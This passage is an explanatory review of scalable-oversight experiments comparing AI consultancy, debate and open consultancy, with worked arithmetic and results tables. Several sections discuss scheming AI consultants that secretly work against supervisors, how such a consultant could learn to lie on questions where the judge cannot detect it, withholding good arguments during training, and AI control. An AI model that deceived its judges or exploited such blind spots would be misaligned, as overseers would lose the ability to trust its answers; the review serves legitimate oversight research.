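On image questions, the judge was significantly less accurate with a consultant than alone. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were probably also less accurate with a consultant than alone on closed tasks. Both did worse with debate than alone, and debate beat consultancy on these tasks, so consultancy must have been worse still if debate's lead held for each judge individually. Debate helped the two middle judges slightly or not at all, so consultancy probably helped them little, if at all.

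Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini Pro 1.5 did not need an advisor exactly as capable as itself. They also suspect that developers have trained these models mainly to answer questions directly, which prepares them poorly for judging others' arguments. Their reading of 12 logic debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 judged wrongly supports this. In 11 of them, the error was the judge's own mistake in logic, and the judge often failed to use the losing debater's correct explanation of the flaw in the other side's case.

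Reluctance to argue for wrong answers ended the New York code project, but it probably doesn't explain the result, because it makes consultancy look better than it is.

### How much a judge can lose

Some simple arithmetic shows why the same advice can help one judge and harm another. Let a be the share of questions the judge gets right alone. Suppose a session corrects a fraction r of the judge's wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of the right ones. Then

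accuracy after the session = a + (1 − a) × r − a × s

and the session helps only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a). A judge who starts at 50% gains whenever r is larger than s. At 60%, r must be more than 1.5 times s, and at 85% it must be more than 5.7 times s, because there are so many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

For example, if a consultancy corrects half of a judge's wrong answers and makes a fifth of the right ones wrong, a judge who starts at 50% accuracy rises to 65%, while a judge who starts at 85% falls to about 76%. Both judges respond to the consultant in the same way, and both are more likely to accept a true argument than a false one.

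Random assignment makes this worse for able judges. Honest consultants are responsible for most changes from a wrong answer to a right one, and dishonest consultants for most changes the other way, but the experimenter assigns equal numbers of each. A judge who is usually right therefore hears a mistaken objection to a right answer much more often than a sound objection to a wrong one. A hidden text helps the consultant by keeping the judge's starting accuracy low, and it can also give honest consultants evidence that dishonest ones don't have, which raises r relative to s.

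### Judges who already hold a view

Story questions are unusual in that the judge has no opinion beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which nearly everyone has an opinion. They recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge claims as true or false. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

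Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with GPT-4o acting as either one consultant or two debaters, and then answered again. GPT-4o received relevant sources to cite. Across 448 sessions of each kind, the judges' accuracy went from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies.

Consultancy shifts judges a great deal, both toward the right answer and away from it. These shifts offset each other in the average, but they are visible when sessions are split by whether the judge was right at the start.

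| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

These figures imply that consultancy corrected 79 of 173 wrong answers (46%) and spoiled 85 of 275 right ones (31%). Judges had some ability to tell honest consultants from dishonest ones, since honest consultants won over three-quarters of the judges who had been wrong, while dishonest consultants won over half of those who had been right. But the correction rate r was only 1.5 times the spoiling rate s, and judges who start at 61.4% accuracy need a ratio of 1.6 to break even. The net loss was six right answers. Rahman and colleagues label this drop significant, but chance could easily produce a split of 79 to 85, so it is fairer to say that consultancy made no difference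 to overall accuracy.

They also write that judges often resist a consultant who disagrees with them. But by their own figures, about half of the judges who had been right gave up their answer when a consultant contradicted it, which suggests that judges often resisted too little.

This happened mostly to people with mainstream views. Their accuracy in consultancies fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while that of sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. When a dishonest consultant disputed a right answer, 39.5% of mainstream judges stuck with that answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Sceptics may be slower to trust a confident advisor citing medical research, but the experiment didn't test this.

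The 15.2-point advantage for mainstream judges mentioned earlier is the gap between their final accuracy in debates (71.1%) and in consultancies. About half of that gap arose because these judges became more accurate during debates, and the other half because they became less accurate during consultancies. In both conditions, they went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions. The benefit of an opponent came almost entirely from protecting answers they already had right, since they went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

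Consultancy also made judges worse at estimating how much they knew. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

This result counts against the idea that an advisor helps whenever it has information the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues' judges also scored about 60% alone, but they gained 18 points from a consultant. The COVID-19 judges believed about 84% of honest consultants and 63% of dishonest ones, a gap of 21 points, compared with 56 for the people who judged stories. One possible reason is that a genuine quotation can often settle a question about a story, while a citation to a medical paper is only as reliable as the advisor's summary of it.

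### Unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested topics on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the supercomputer Frontier became in 2022 the first public machine to perform a billion billion calculations per second, and the false one was that it became the first to reach a thousandth of that speed. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisors, with no more than 100 words per turn and no hidden text. Each person judged one session and answered before and after it.

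Accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy (from 41 to 39 right answers among 80 people). With debate, it rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 right answers among 92 people), a significant gain (p = 0.028). A second debate group answered a question about a related subject after the debate, to test whether what they had learned carried over. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the gain was not significant.

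The debate group's 16-point gain overstates the benefit of debate, because the group happened to start well below chance. If everyone had forgotten their first answer and guessed, the group would still have gained nine points. Debate's final score was nine points higher than consultancy's, but by a rough calculation a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four with groups of this size. The consultancy figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so a modest benefit from consultancy is possible, but a gain like the one in Khan and colleagues' story experiment is very unlikely.

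These people started at 51%, so any ability to tell an honest consultant from a dishonest one would have raised their score. Knowing little about the subject was therefore not enough to make the consultant useful to them. Carro and colleagues found that consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. A stronger advisor who offers no checkable evidence may be about as convincing when wrong as when right, and a judge who knows little about the subject can't tell the difference.

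The researchers tried consultancy on one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which already knew most of the answers. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies (p = 0.041) and from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates (p = 0.068). A drop is to be expected when a judge starts with such high accuracy, because correcting every mistake would have raised its accuracy by less than 16 points, while changing a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones would have lowered it by 17.

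In another version, they instructed half the Sonnet 4 judges to believe a true general statement about the subject and half to believe a false one. Consultancy lowered the first group's accuracy from 92% to 75% and raised the second's from 11% to 21%. Debate raised the first group's accuracy from 91% to 93% and lowered the second's from 13% to 8%. A lone consultant who disagreed with the judge could persuade it to drop its assigned belief, whether that belief was true or false. In a debate, the judge always had someone arguing for what it had been told to believe. Overall accuracy barely changed under either method. The instructions told the judges both to keep their assigned view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some of these results may reflect how the model handled conflicting instructions.

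Debate had mixed effects on the other model judges. Without an instructed belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. They add that the judge's ability must be neither too close to the advisor's nor too far below it. This claim about ability is tentative because they did not vary the gap directly, and people, who presumably had the largest gap with the advisor, also benefited from debate.

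### Judging answers that a computer can check

In training, a judge usually decides whether a model's answer is right, and this decision becomes the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how well a weaker model could do this with and without an advisor. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and draw the resulting grid. The researchers could check every answer automatically, and the judge could see the whole problem.

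Unlike the consultants in the previous experiments, this one solves the problem itself and then defends its own solution, and nobody tells it to defend a wrong one. In the debates, a second copy of the same model, called the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and explains why.

Accuracy would again reward a judge who just trusts the advisor, so Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for right answers with an equivalent score for wrong answers. The F1 score for right answers combines the share of approved answers that were right with the share of right answers that the judge approved. If 74% of the solutions were right, a judge who approved everything would have a macro-F1 of about 0.42.

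| Advisor and judge | Task | Problems solved alone, advisor / judge | Debate's lead over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
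| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped only when the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did alone, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely reporting them. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, so the critic seems to have replaced the judge's effort without improving on it. The researchers have only five pairs of models and treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

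For the first pair, they also report results for a judge that saw only the proposed solution. They repeated the test with the advisor's own model, Qwen3.5-122B, as the judge.

| What the judge saw | Macro-F1, 35B judge | Macro-F1, 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The solution and the consultant's defence of it | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The solution and one message from the critic | 0.846 | 0.847 |
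| The full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The consultant's defence added about three points for the weaker judge and almost nothing for the stronger one, while a single critical message added 19 and five points respectively. In the puzzles, a consultant's explanation helped judges recognise correct solutions but also led them to approve more wrong ones, even though the consultant was sincere and usually right. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than they did in consultancies. Approving wrong solutions is harmful in training because it rewards the model for flawed work.

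Using two consultants did not reliably help. When they solved the problem independently and each defended their own solution, the 35B judge improved by two points, which was not statistically significant, and Qwen3-4B got almost six points worse.

The consultancy score also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the consultant's defence and to work through an example before deciding. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the 35B judge's score for consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, and its score with the solution alone rose by about as much. Its score in debates hardly changed, so debate's lead halved to 7.3 points. The instructions had apparently encouraged the judge to invent objections to correct solutions.

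### Must the advisor be more capable than the judge?

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a theorem that consultancy can be guaranteed to help a judge only if at least one consultant is more capable than the judge. Unlike the rest of this literature, they use "consultancy" for a setup in which two consultants give different answers to a question, one of them right, and may discuss it before the judge decides. They assume that a single number measures each participant's capability, that a more capable participant is more often right, and that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which both consultants agree.

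The proof uses a case in which the judge ends up worse off even though there is no capability gap. Two consultants have no capability at all, so each is equally likely to be the one with the right answer. The second consultant then adopts whatever the first one said, so their agreed answer is right half the time. If the judge rejects agreed answers no more than 2% of the time, the judge's accuracy can't exceed 51%, and a judge who would have scored 70% alone loses at least 19 points.

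The proof depends mostly on the assumption that the judge defers to the consultants. A judge free to ignore them could never be forced below 70%. The proof also covers only consultants with zero capability, so it is more an example of possible harm than a general account of when harm occurs. The theorem makes a capability gap necessary but doesn't show that a gap is sufficient.

When a lone consultant's answer is assigned at random, a gap in ability between consultant and judge does not protect a judge who always defers. In experiments, too, such a gap has not been enough to ensure that a consultant helps. The weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, Gemma 7B, probably did worse on closed tasks with a consultant than without one, and the people in Carro and colleagues' study did not measurably benefit from consulting Claude Opus 4.5.

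In Jiang and colleagues' own experiment, most of the judges' gain from advice came from having the choices narrowed to two answers. The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Weak model judges scored 19.6% alone, 57.0% after reading both models' independent arguments (a form of double consultancy), 49.2% after a debate, and 62.1% when the two models tried to resolve their disagreement together. Flipping a coin to choose between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, and always trusting the stronger model of each pair would have scored 64.6%.

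## What changes when the consultant picks its own answer?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided which answer the consultant would defend. In March 2024 Fabien Roger proposed letting the consultant choose, an arrangement he named in *Open consultancy*. He had in mind an AI system that knows more than its supervisors and may be scheming, meaning that it secretly works against them while appearing to cooperate. Roger argued that although such a system could defend whichever answer suited it, letting it choose is usually safe if developers train it to be as convincing as possible.

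### How the training works

Roger's version trains the consultant on the judge's verdicts, which most consultancy experiments do not do. For each question with two possible answers:

1. The consultant picks an answer.
2. The consultant writes a justification for it.
3. The judge reads both and states how likely the answer is to be correct. This probability is the consultant's reward.

After training, a supervisor with a new question asks the consultant to pick a side and takes that pick as the answer, without involving the judge. In the ordinary version that Roger compares it with, a random draw assigns the consultant's side, and the judge still decides every new question after training.

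The judge has to get each question right in ordinary consultancy, but in open consultancy the judge only supplies a training signal, so scattered mistakes do little harm unless they tend to favour false answers.

If the consultant becomes reliable, a judge who learns from experience will start giving every answer close to 100%. The reward will then be the same whatever the consultant does, and training will stop changing the consultant. Roger's solution is for the judge to score each justification as if the side had been assigned at random. To train such a judge, developers would find similar questions with known answers, have a consultant argue for randomly assigned sides, and teach the judge to recognise when the side is correct. Open consultancy would thus still use ordinary consultancy, but only to train the judge.

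### When the truth has the edge

Roger's condition for success concerns one question at a time. Let u be the convincingness of the best case the consultant can make for the correct answer, and v the convincingness of its best case for the wrong one. A consultant that knows both numbers and maximises its reward will pick the answer with the larger one. So

open consultancy gives the correct answer if and only if u > v

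In the earlier example, a judge gives the true answer 0.8 and the false answer 0.6 after hearing the best case for each. In ordinary consultancy this judge is right half the time. An open consultant earns 0.8 for arguing for the true answer and 0.6 for the false one, so once trained it picks the true answer every time. A scheming consultant that preferred the false answer would earn 0.2 less reward whenever it argued for that answer, and training would push it back towards the true one.

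If the two numbers are reversed, the open consultant picks the false answer every time, while the ordinary judge is still right half the time. So a consultant that can predict the judge perfectly picks the true answer on exactly the questions where the judge finds it more convincing.

Ties are also dangerous, because when u equals v a scheming consultant can pick the wrong answer without losing any reward. Roger responds that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. But supervisors would have to know which questions these are, and they are consulting the AI because they can't settle the questions themselves.

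### A judge whose verdicts are noisy

When u is larger than v, a debate judge who compares the two arguments should also pick the truth, so this condition alone gives open consultancy no advantage over debate. Roger's argument that open consultancy can beat debate depends on noise, meaning accidental features of an argument that make it more or less convincing to a particular judge.

In his first model, the convincingness of the case for the truth follows a bell curve with mean ε and standard deviation σ. The case for the falsehood follows one with mean −ε and the same standard deviation. Convincingness here is a score that can be negative, not a probability. A debate judge picks the correct answer when the first score exceeds the second. The difference between them has mean 2ε and standard deviation σ√2, so

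probability that debate is right = Φ(√2 × ε/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose ε is a tenth of σ, so the two averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Debate is then right about 56% of the time. Ordinary consultancy is right about 54% of the time, even if the judge knows to accept every argument that scores above zero. An open consultant can't predict the noise on a particular question, but it earns more on average by defending the truth, so its best policy is to do that every time. If it knows which answer is true, it is always right.

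| ε/σ | Ordinary consultancy | Debate | Trained open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 92% | 100% |

The judge is equally unreliable in every column. Debate passes the judge's noise on to the final answer, whereas training averages it out over many verdicts. With ε at a tenth of σ, the difference between the averages would reach twice its standard error after about 200 verdicts on each side.

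Roger assumes that the noise in the two arguments is independent, that the consultant can't predict it, and that putting the arguments side by side does not change how convincing either is. He calls these assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

The unpredictability of the noise matters most for the 100% figure. If the consultant could predict all the noise, it would pick whichever answer would score higher on each question and be right 56% of the time, the same as debate. In the row with ε/σ at 0.1, predicting even 1% of the variance in the noise would lower its accuracy to 92%, and predicting 10% would lower it to 67%. A consultant therefore becomes less trustworthy as it gets better at predicting the judge's quirks, at least when the truth has only a small advantage.

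### Judges with blind spots and answers that need working out

In Roger's second model, which resembles the QuALITY experiments, a consultant quotes from a long text to a judge who understands only Spanish. Very few of the texts are in Spanish. A Spanish quotation supporting the correct answer makes the judge certain of it, and any other quotation leaves the judge's confidence at 50%. The consultant doesn't know that the judge understands only Spanish, so the questions on which the judge can tell who is right seem random to it.

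If 2% of the texts are in Spanish, debate gets all of those right and half of the rest, for 51% overall. An open consultant that always defends the truth earns an average reward of 0.51, while one that always defends the falsehood earns at most 0.50. The difference is small, but since the consultant can't tell which questions are safe to lie about, its best policy is to be honest on all of them. If it noticed that the judge reacted only to Spanish, it would have no reason to be honest about anything else.

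The last model concerns chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. Some mathematical claims can be settled only by a long calculation whose result is hard to predict. A debater assigned an answer has little reason to do such a calculation in front of the judge, since half the time it will support the opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend whatever result it gives. Roger thinks a judge might even encourage this, because starting a calculation without knowing the result is a sign of good faith.

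He also gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY if developers trained the consultant with reinforcement learning. He gave 50% for the same result on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, if the consultant reasoned before choosing and the judge was less capable or had fewer resources.

Roger's evidence for the QuALITY prediction came from Khan and colleagues' experiments, where judges believed honest consultants more often than dishonest ones even after the researchers had made both more persuasive. The gap in win rates narrowed as the consultants became more persuasive, but Roger expected it to widen in log-odds, which he considers the natural scale for rewards. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability for an answer and the probability against it. If a judge believes honest consultants 90% of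 the time and dishonest ones 80%, the gap is ten percentage points, or 0.81 in log-odds. If the rates rise to 99% and 97%, the gap shrinks to two points but grows to 1.12 in log-odds. A reward on this scale would still clearly favour honesty when nearly every argument succeeded.

Roger thus attributes the poor consultancy scores in the 2024 study mostly to noisy judges. If a consultant could not predict which lies would work, it might learn to tell the truth even from the eight-point advantage that model judges gave honest consultants in that study.

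Some failures would affect debate and open consultancy equally, as Roger acknowledges. An AI that could cause a catastrophe with a few actions might do so before training had corrected it. An AI might also avoid trying out good arguments during training, so that training never reinforced them. Both methods also fail if the AI is so persuasive that it can defend wrong answers as effectively as right ones.

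### Does the truth keep its edge without an opponent?

Akbir Khan objected that Roger treats convincingness as a fixed property of an argument, whereas Khan thought it also depends on the judge and the method. An argument for the truth may be persuasive in a debate, where the judge can see that the other side has no good answer to it, but in a consultancy the same argument may be no more persuasive than a lie. Khan illustrated this with his example about the square root of 3. He saw no reason to believe that u is larger than v when the judge hears only one side.

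Khan argued that if v is larger, ordinary consultancy is clearly the safer method, because a scheming consultant that can choose its side will mislead at every opportunity. He was also unimpressed by the cases in which the truth has the advantage, since he expected every method to work well there.

Khan thought the objection mattered more for some kinds of research than others. In scalable oversight, the main problem is that the judge lacks expertise. In AI control, researchers look for safeguards that work even if a model is trying to subvert its supervisors, usually with a limited budget for checking its work. He considered open consultancy a better baseline for AI control than ordinary consultancy.

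Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AI systems, especially if they gained little from reasoning before choosing an answer, because how arguments respond to each other often matters. But he thought only experiments could show on which tasks this begins to matter. He conceded that he might have overstated how far open consultancy dominates ordinary consultancy, though he still expected supervisors to be able to identify the questions on which the judge has no signal.

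The human results above suggest that each man is right, but about different tasks. Honest consultants had a large advantage over dishonest ones on story questions, a smaller one on COVID-19 claims and no measurable advantage on unfamiliar science. Roger's method would therefore probably get a useful reward signal on story questions and almost none on unfamiliar science.

Even a large average gap doesn't guarantee that the true answer is more convincing on every question. If a consultant can recognise the kinds of question on which lies succeed, training will teach it to lie on those and be honest on the others.

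### Letting debaters choose too

Julian Michael replied that a model can choose its own answer in debate too. In proper debate training, he argued, the reward for winning should also shape how the model decides what to answer. A model trained this way would pick the answer it expected to be most convincing and debate it against the answer next most likely to win. The judge could also see the model's estimates of each answer's chance of winning. He called this "open" debate and considered it the fair comparison for open consultancy.

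Michael thought a debater could also benefit from reasoning first. It could generate many chains of thought and choose an answer based on the ones they led to. The result of the debate could then feed back into this process.

Roger accepted the main point and said he had not considered what happens when a debate's result serves as the reward, but he disagreed about the reasoning. He said sampling chains of thought may be a good way to justify a correct answer but a terrible way to justify a wrong one, because a sound calculation rarely ends in a wrong answer. The opposing debater would have to start from its answer and write a justification to fit. Roger suspected that on some tasks the open consultant's reasoning would be so much stronger as evidence than a justification written this way that it would be odd to call the exchange a debate.

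He had already suggested two ways of combining the methods. In "distilled debate", a model learns to predict who would win a debate, and its prediction becomes the answer. This keeps the benefit of rebuttals in training while averaging out the judge's noise. However, the final decision is harder for people to inspect, and the model loses much of the advantage of reasoning before it commits. In the other, the debate judge also reads the open consultant's chain of thought, and the debaters can argue about it. People can follow that decision more easily, but the judge's noise affects the result again.

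### Old sessions, newly sorted

Kenton and colleagues were the first of the groups discussed here to report results for what they called open consultancy and open debate. They reused sessions in which their consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5, had defended each of the two answers to every question. For each question, they kept the session in which it defended the answer it had given when asked directly, with access to the source text if there was one. For debates, they labeled the debater defending that answer the "protagonist". The label didn't change the debates, so overall accuracy in open debate was the same as in ordinary debate.

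On every task, judges tended to follow the consultant's choice at least as often as they followed the protagonist's in open debate. They were highly accurate when the consultant's answer was right and did badly when it was wrong. This difference was much smaller in open debate, where judges were somewhat less accurate than in consultancy when the chosen answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

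Despite this, judges were not more accurate overall with open debate than with open consultancy. On tasks with a hidden text, they were more accurate with open consultancy. On closed tasks and image questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy. How often the consultant was right explains these results.

| Task type | Consultant's own answer right | Questions with a wrong answer | Points of error-catching needed to offset one point of lost trust |
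|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 88% | about 46 of 384 | 7.3 |
| Closed | 84% | about 102 of 640 | 5.3 |
| Images | 71% | about 37 of 128 | 2.4 |

The last column is calculated from the first. On hidden-text tasks, 88 of every 100 answers are right. If an opponent makes the judge reject one more of every hundred right answers, the judge must catch about seven more of every hundred wrong answers to keep overall accuracy the same. An opponent can therefore make a judge much better at spotting errors without raising overall accuracy.

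Kenton and colleagues care more about the errors because of how they would affect training. If the judge approves wrong answers as readily as right ones, the reward reinforces the consultant's mistakes along with its correct answers. They conclude that open debate is less likely than open consultancy to amplify mistakes. Their evidence comes from relatively few questions, as the third column shows. Those questions were also probably harder than average, so the results don't show how judges would treat a consultant that lied about easy ones.

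### The filtering error

Roger helped to correct these results. In an online discussion of the work by Kenton and colleagues, he welcomed the open consultancy experiments but said he found them hard to interpret without knowing how models scored when answering directly. When he compared the figures himself, it seemed that a weak judge would have scored higher by trusting the consultant. Kenton said this led the team to check the code that selected the sessions.

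They found that their code had mistakenly kept the sessions in which the consultant defended the answer the weak judge gave when asked directly, instead of the answer the consultant would have given. Because the weaker judge makes more mistakes, the consultant in these sessions must have defended wrong answers more often than it would have chosen to.

After the correction, weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy rose to about the level the consultant's model reached by answering directly, which put open consultancy ahead of open debate. The protagonist's win rate in open debate rose slightly, but debate accuracy stayed the same because only the label had changed. Kenton and colleagues updated the paper, and the conference version, published later in 2024, reports the corrected results.

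The correction strengthened Roger's case that ordinary consultancy is a weak baseline. It also showed how little the judges were adding. If a weak judge scores about as well as the consultant alone, the most likely explanation is that the judge mostly defers to the consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues raised this concern about OpenTrust.

### Why this was not Roger's method

In the discussion, Roger pointed out that Kenton and colleagues scored the judge's verdict, whereas he would train the consultant and then take its pick as the answer. He accepted that judging each answer was another reasonable way to use an open consultant, and the only reasonable one for anyone who assumes that consultants are honest. Kenton replied that his team scored the judge because they were interested in the feedback a consultant would receive during training.

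Training makes a bigger difference than scoring. The consultants in the re-sorted sessions were told which answer to defend and happened to believe it, so they never chose one. A consultant trained by Roger's method would pick the answer that the judge found most convincing. Roger wanted to find out whether the consultant would also believe that answer.

He was not surprised that open consultancy did badly when the consultant was mistaken. He described it as a method for extracting what a model believes, not for catching its errors. Even if it worked perfectly, a consultant with Gemini Pro 1.5's knowledge would be wrong on about 12% of the hidden-text questions. Open consultancy therefore suits cases where supervisors are confident that the AI knows the answer and worry only that it might not tell them.

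The re-sorted sessions also don't test the condition u > v, which compares the two answers to the same question. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers that the consultant would have chosen, but those were answers to different questions.

Roger was most interested in an experiment that would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and test whether it learned to defend answers it thought were false when they were easier to argue for. He suggested a harder version that adds a small bonus for wrong answers. If the consultant still learned to be honest, the incentive for honesty would have to be larger than the bonus, and the result would be less likely to be luck. In the Spanish example, where honesty earns only 0.01 more, a bonus of 0.05 would be enough to make the consultant lie.

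A cheaper version would skip training and have the consultant write eight arguments for each answer, then submit whichever one the judge found most convincing. Roger warned that this gives the consultant something like a perfect model of the judge, and in his noise model, open consultancy loses its advantage in that case.

The closest existing result is Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the RLHF experiment on story questions. With the newer language model, accuracy rose when the language model and the reward model both had the full story, and stayed near chance when neither did. Training for approval can therefore lead a model to choose right answers when the truth has a clear advantage, as Roger's condition predicts. But the successful run doesn't show what would happen with a judge who sees only the consultant's quotations, which is the case that matters for consultancy.

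### A critic who is free to agree

In open debate as Kenton and colleagues defined it, one debater must still oppose the protagonist, even when the protagonist is right. They suggested trying a version in which both debaters could choose the same answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes such a test, adding mathematics problems to the code and puzzle experiments mentioned earlier. The post's baseline is open consultancy, since the consultant defends its own solution.

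| Task | Advisor and judge | Debate's lead over open consultancy, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (not significant) |
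| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (not significant) |

Here debate beat open consultancy on plain accuracy in five of eight comparisons and was never significantly worse. One likely reason this differs from the 2024 result is that a critic who can agree doesn't have to attack correct solutions, so the judge loses less trust in right answers. The tasks and models also differ, so this is a guess.

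Open consultants also persuaded judges too easily. With Claude Opus 4.6 as consultant, the judge agreed every time and so scored 60.8%, the share of puzzles that the consultant had solved. On mathematics, removing the consultant's later turns raised the judge's macro-F1 (the balanced score explained earlier) in all three pairs of models, for example from 0.535 to 0.641 with the two larger Qwen models. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the longer consultancies led to far more false agreement.

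In his comments on the post, Michael doubted that these were really debates. He thought a critic who chooses its own stance and shows its reasoning is closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to an opponent. He agreed that open consultancy can seem a more realistic baseline, but thought that scalable oversight research still needs to test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial and said they planned to train models under both arrangements. In the cooperative version, the two models would get no reward when they agreed, and a penalty if both were wrong. A supervisor could apply that penalty only to questions with known answers.

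### People who know the advisor is usually right

All of these open-answer results come from model judges. The closest evidence about people is the study by Recchia and colleagues, in which participants did worse than they would have by always accepting the model's answer.

The over-trust is clearest on the questions the model got wrong, where about 62% of participants ended up with the wrong answer. The share rises to 70% if we exclude cases in which the model corrected itself during the conversation. Some of these participants would also have been wrong without the model.

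Recchia and colleagues also tested whether extra help would make people more discerning. Reading arguments for both answers before the conversation improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants who did their own research online became more confident in the model's answers, including the incorrect ones.

These participants might still have been a useful source of rewards for Roger's method, because they accepted about 82% of right answers and only about 62% of wrong ones. But part of that difference may come from what they already knew, or from the right and wrong answers being to different questions, and the comparison again doesn't involve two answers to the same question.

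The study also casts doubt on one of Roger's requirements, that the judge score each justification as if the side had been chosen at random. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that the model had chosen its own answer and was usually right, and they moved towards its answer even when it was wrong. A model judge could learn to score this way from training on randomly assigned sides, but people would have to set aside a good reason to trust the advisor in every verdict.

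## How much of debate's lead comes from hearing both sides?

Unlike consultancy, debate gives a judge a case for each answer and lets the advisors attack each other's arguments. Most experiments compare debate with a single consultant, so they can't show which of these differences helps. Arnesen and colleagues separated them by adding two baselines in which the judge hears both answers defended but neither advisor sees what the other has written.

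### Two consultants instead of one

The researchers call the ordinary version *single consultancy*. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge assesses two single consultancies on the same question, one for each answer, without seeing them together, and the researchers average the resulting probabilities. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both consultants' speeches side by side and gives one verdict. The consultants know the other answer and are told to criticise it, but they never see anyone argue for it.

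Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing a consultant defend it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after hearing a consultant defend that one. Judging from one session at a time, this judge is right in the first case and wrong in the second. The second session leaves 0.4 for the true answer, so its average probability across the two sessions is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, and the averaged judgment is correct. Part of consultancy's weakness therefore comes from the judge hearing only one side at a time, and averaging removes that part without any rebuttal.

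More generally, if u is the probability the judge gives the true answer when a consultant defends it, and v the probability the judge gives the false answer when a consultant defends that,

the ensemble is right if and only if (u + 1 − v)/2 > ½, that is, if u > v

Roger's open consultancy depends on this condition. Averaging also cancels any general tendency to trust or doubt consultants. If the judge in the example became more trusting and added 0.1 to both probabilities, the average would still be (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6.

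Averaging can also lower accuracy. When the judge believes one consultant and not the other, the ensemble and single consultancy do equally well. When the judge believes both or neither, single consultancy is right half the time, while the ensemble's answer is the one with the higher probability. Averaging therefore raises accuracy if the true answer gets the higher probability on more than half of these questions, and lowers it if the true answer does so on fewer than half.

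Double consultancy lets the judge compare the two cases directly. A judge who reads them together may notice that both consultants quote the same scene and that one has left out how it ends. In separate sessions, the judge sees only one case and has to guess how strong the other would be. The single-consultancy instructions tell the judge to reject the consultant's answer if a consultant defending the right answer would have had stronger arguments.

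### Training one model to debate and another to consult

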